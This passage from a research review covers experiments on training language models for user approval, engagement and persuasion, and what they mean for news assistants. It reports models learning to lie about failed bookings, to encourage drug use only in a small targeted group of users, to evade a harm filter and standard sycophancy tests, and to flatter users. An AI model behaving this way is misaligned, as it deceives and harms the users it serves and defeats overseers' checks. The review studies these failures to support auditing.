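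The researchers tested one sales model, a trained Llama, on people, who preferred its product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 choices. Simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that simulated audiences can predict which advertisements appeal to people, though only 38 people took part. It does not show that people would reward invented numbers in the news.

The experiment therefore shows that training a model for likes can make it less accurate even when it is told to stay accurate. It doesn't show that this usually happens, and the 188.6% figure is a poor estimate of the effect's likely size.

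### Learning which users to manipulate

Unlike El and Zou's models, which wrote one post for everybody, an assistant talks to one person at a time. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such an assistant might learn from users' ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

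The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most situations. Within a few rounds of the new training, it learned harmful ways to earn approval. It strongly endorsed whatever political view a user's question implied, however extreme. When a booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in these users and gave everyone else ordinary advice. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe the person as gullible.

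Such a small group is enough because the model can give different users different replies. If a harmful reply pleases 2% of users and displeases the rest, a model that treated everyone alike would learn to avoid it, but one that can tell the two groups apart gets good ratings from both by giving the harmful reply only to the 2%.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour in two ways. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data, even as 75% of it, barely reduced the behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another LLM remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which the filter often missed.

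Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users regardless of merit, often showed no change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the tests did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real users do. They also concede that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiment is still evidence against treating a short horizon as a sufficient safeguard, because the training optimised for only one or two turns ahead.

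### Approval from real users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

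This is strong evidence that a developer can soon regret releasing a model that did well in an A/B test. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery people soon tire of, but optimising for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing what its users want, as in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

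Meta has published a test that better isolates the effect of the reward. Users of its assistant can react to a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different weight on predicted hearts but the same weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

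| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase brought the rate to 0.128%. They often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and the version with the highest weight began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. As with feeds, the effect therefore depends on which behaviour the company rewards. Rewarding hearts can shorten conversations, while rewarding time spent would presumably lengthen them.

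Han and colleagues show that training on real users' reactions can produce a mild form of the gaming seen in simulations. They did not report whether the answers became less accurate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper from Meta, concluded that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictions favour long answers over asking what the person meant. The team kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

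*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies of how sycophancy affects users, with 1,604 participants. Some of them discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a more neutral model. Sycophancy made people less inclined to behave generously towards others and more dependent on the AI. The conversations were about personal quarrels, so the studies show that approval-seeking replies can change people's judgement, but they don't show how such replies would change beliefs about the news.

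### Persuasion and accuracy

A developer could also train a model to change people's minds rather than please them. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) further supports this explanation, finding that the AI lost its advantage over expert human persuaders when its throughput was restricted.

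Telling models to use information made them more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction, and 78% of the time under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, then had the chatbot send the reply with the highest prediction from at least 12 candidates. For the open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The experiment measured the same problem as the earlier calculation about clickable headlines, but with replies selected for persuasion instead of clicks.

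Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of this process rather than the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of ones it can state accurately.

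The combined effect could still be large. Under the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. Participants saw about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Such a conversation could leave someone with more knowledge and more false beliefs.

Training a model to persuade does not always make it less accurate. Training models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, though it had no significant effect on persuasion. Accuracy also depends on the developer's training methods, since GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

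### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people a political conversation with a chatbot, but most people rarely start one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it quietly argued with a randomly chosen group of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

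This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.069. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the first effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point of support and the second to 21.

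The quiet version mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered a mention. Adjusting for this raises the estimate only to 0.068, so the rarity of mentions is just part of the explanation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that promotes a company's own view, rather than one trained for approval. Because it disagreed with users, they rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they had not been told which version they had. A chatbot that agrees with its users would probably not provoke this reaction. Users' displeasure may therefore offer some protection against covert persuasion but much less against flattery.

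### What AI assistants do to beliefs about the news

Assistants can misinform people without having learned to please them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) have tested how accurately assistants answer questions about the news. These tests measure errors but don't identify their causes. An assistant might give the wrong price for the road charge because it found an unreliable website, misread a good one or relied on old information. To attribute errors to approval training, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without it.

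Accuracy tests also don't measure what users end up believing. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for political information in the run-up to the 2024 election. They then asked 1,147 people to research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling true statements from false ones.

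The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 in the chatbots' favour, while the overall gain from research was 0.26. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any difference below 0.05 as negligible, but the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, well past that limit in both directions. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of learning from using chatbots, but not a modest advantage for either method.

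In a second study, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to the average result. This is reassuring, but the average could hide opposite effects. A sycophantic model would strengthen whatever belief a person already held, true or false, so the average might not change. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects could also cancel out. The researchers also told the model to flatter people, whereas training it to win approval could teach it subtler methods.

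Across nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues (2026), conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, so persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model that tried to correct political misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was biased. A news assistant may therefore need a reputation for fairness to correct people's misconceptions.

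An assistant can also affect how people interpret the news without arguing for anything. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that GPT's explanations influenced how participants judged news articles, although the researchers had not designed them to persuade. Govers and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), found that AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced. A resident who read such a summary of the road charge debate might misjudge how divided the city was, even if every sentence in it was true.

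None of these studies trained an assistant for approval and then measured what its users believed about the news. A company could run this experiment by randomly assigning people to assistants trained with or without a reward based on users' ratings, then asking those people factual questions about the news. Researchers would need to report results separately for people who began with true beliefs and people who began with false ones.

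### Which findings on feeds apply to information agents

Of the problems seen in feeds, the one with engagement proxies applies most directly to assistants. Meta's assistant began saying needless goodbyes after it was rewarded for heart reactions, much as X's weight on replies can favour quarrels. Assistants may be more prone to this problem because they can write whatever earns the reward, while a feed can only rank what people have already posted.

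Feeds and assistants are less comparable in how much political content people see. A feed shows politics to people who did not ask for it, whereas an assistant mostly answers questions. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which 5.75% of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. An assistant that sent people a daily news briefing would be more like a feed.

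Some effects on opinion could last after people stop using an assistant. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. The explanation proposed for lasting effects on X, that people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced, doesn't apply there because the experiment involved no followed accounts. Assistants can also remember their users, and that information can be moved to a new assistant. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used AI to bring a document from their old assistant describing their preferences. No one has tested whether a remembered profile prolongs the effects of flattery.

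There is weak evidence that the gap between what people do and what they say they want also exists with chatbots. People assigned to the quietly persuasive chatbot sent about as many messages as everyone else but were less willing to continue using it. The evidence is weak because the researchers paid them for ten conversations a week. Asking users what they want may not settle the matter. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said that constant validation made its feedback meaningless, while others valued it as emotional support. An assistant could at least ask each person whether they wanted reassurance or criticism, though a preference for reassurance would not justify telling them that a false claim was true.

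AI answers probably affect what publishers produce in a different way from Facebook's ranking. The ranking sent more readers to publishers that ran divisive stories, whereas an AI answer can use a publisher's work without sending it readers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked 900 Americans, who clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that well over half of the cited pages carried advertising, so their publishers lose income when readers stay on Google.

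Xu and colleagues also found that the sites Google's summaries cited were more credible than the others on the first page of results. The summaries may therefore favour good reporting while reducing the income that pays for it. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page, which gives publishers a reason to write for the AI system as well as for search rankings. Researchers still need to measure whether publishers have changed what they produce in response, as they do for feeds.

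The comparison fails most clearly on specifying editorial values. A conventional recommender needs labels and weights before it can apply a guideline about the range of views on local issues. An LLM can read the guideline, check a draft answer about the road charge against it, and add a missing argument. This could preserve more of the guideline's meaning than a diversity score does. The newspaper would still have to decide whether to give views equal space or space in proportion to their support, because a model can apply either rule but has no authority to choose between them.

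Training rewards can also work against a written standard. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, and OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. A standard is more useful if a separate check enforces it. El and Zou's check for invented numbers compared each post with its source, so it could have stopped many of the posts containing such numbers before publication. It would work less well as a training target, because a model could learn to mislead in ways the check misses, as the booking assistant did.

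An assistant would be harder for outsiders to audit than a feed in one respect, because its conversations are private and nobody else can reply to correct a mistake. But outsiders can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing only who seems to be asking. If it told drivers and cyclists different prices for the same road charge, the cause would almost certainly be how it adapts to users, not a gap in its knowledge. The test would have to cover many kinds of user, including those who seem unusually trusting, or it could miss a model that misleads only 2% of users.
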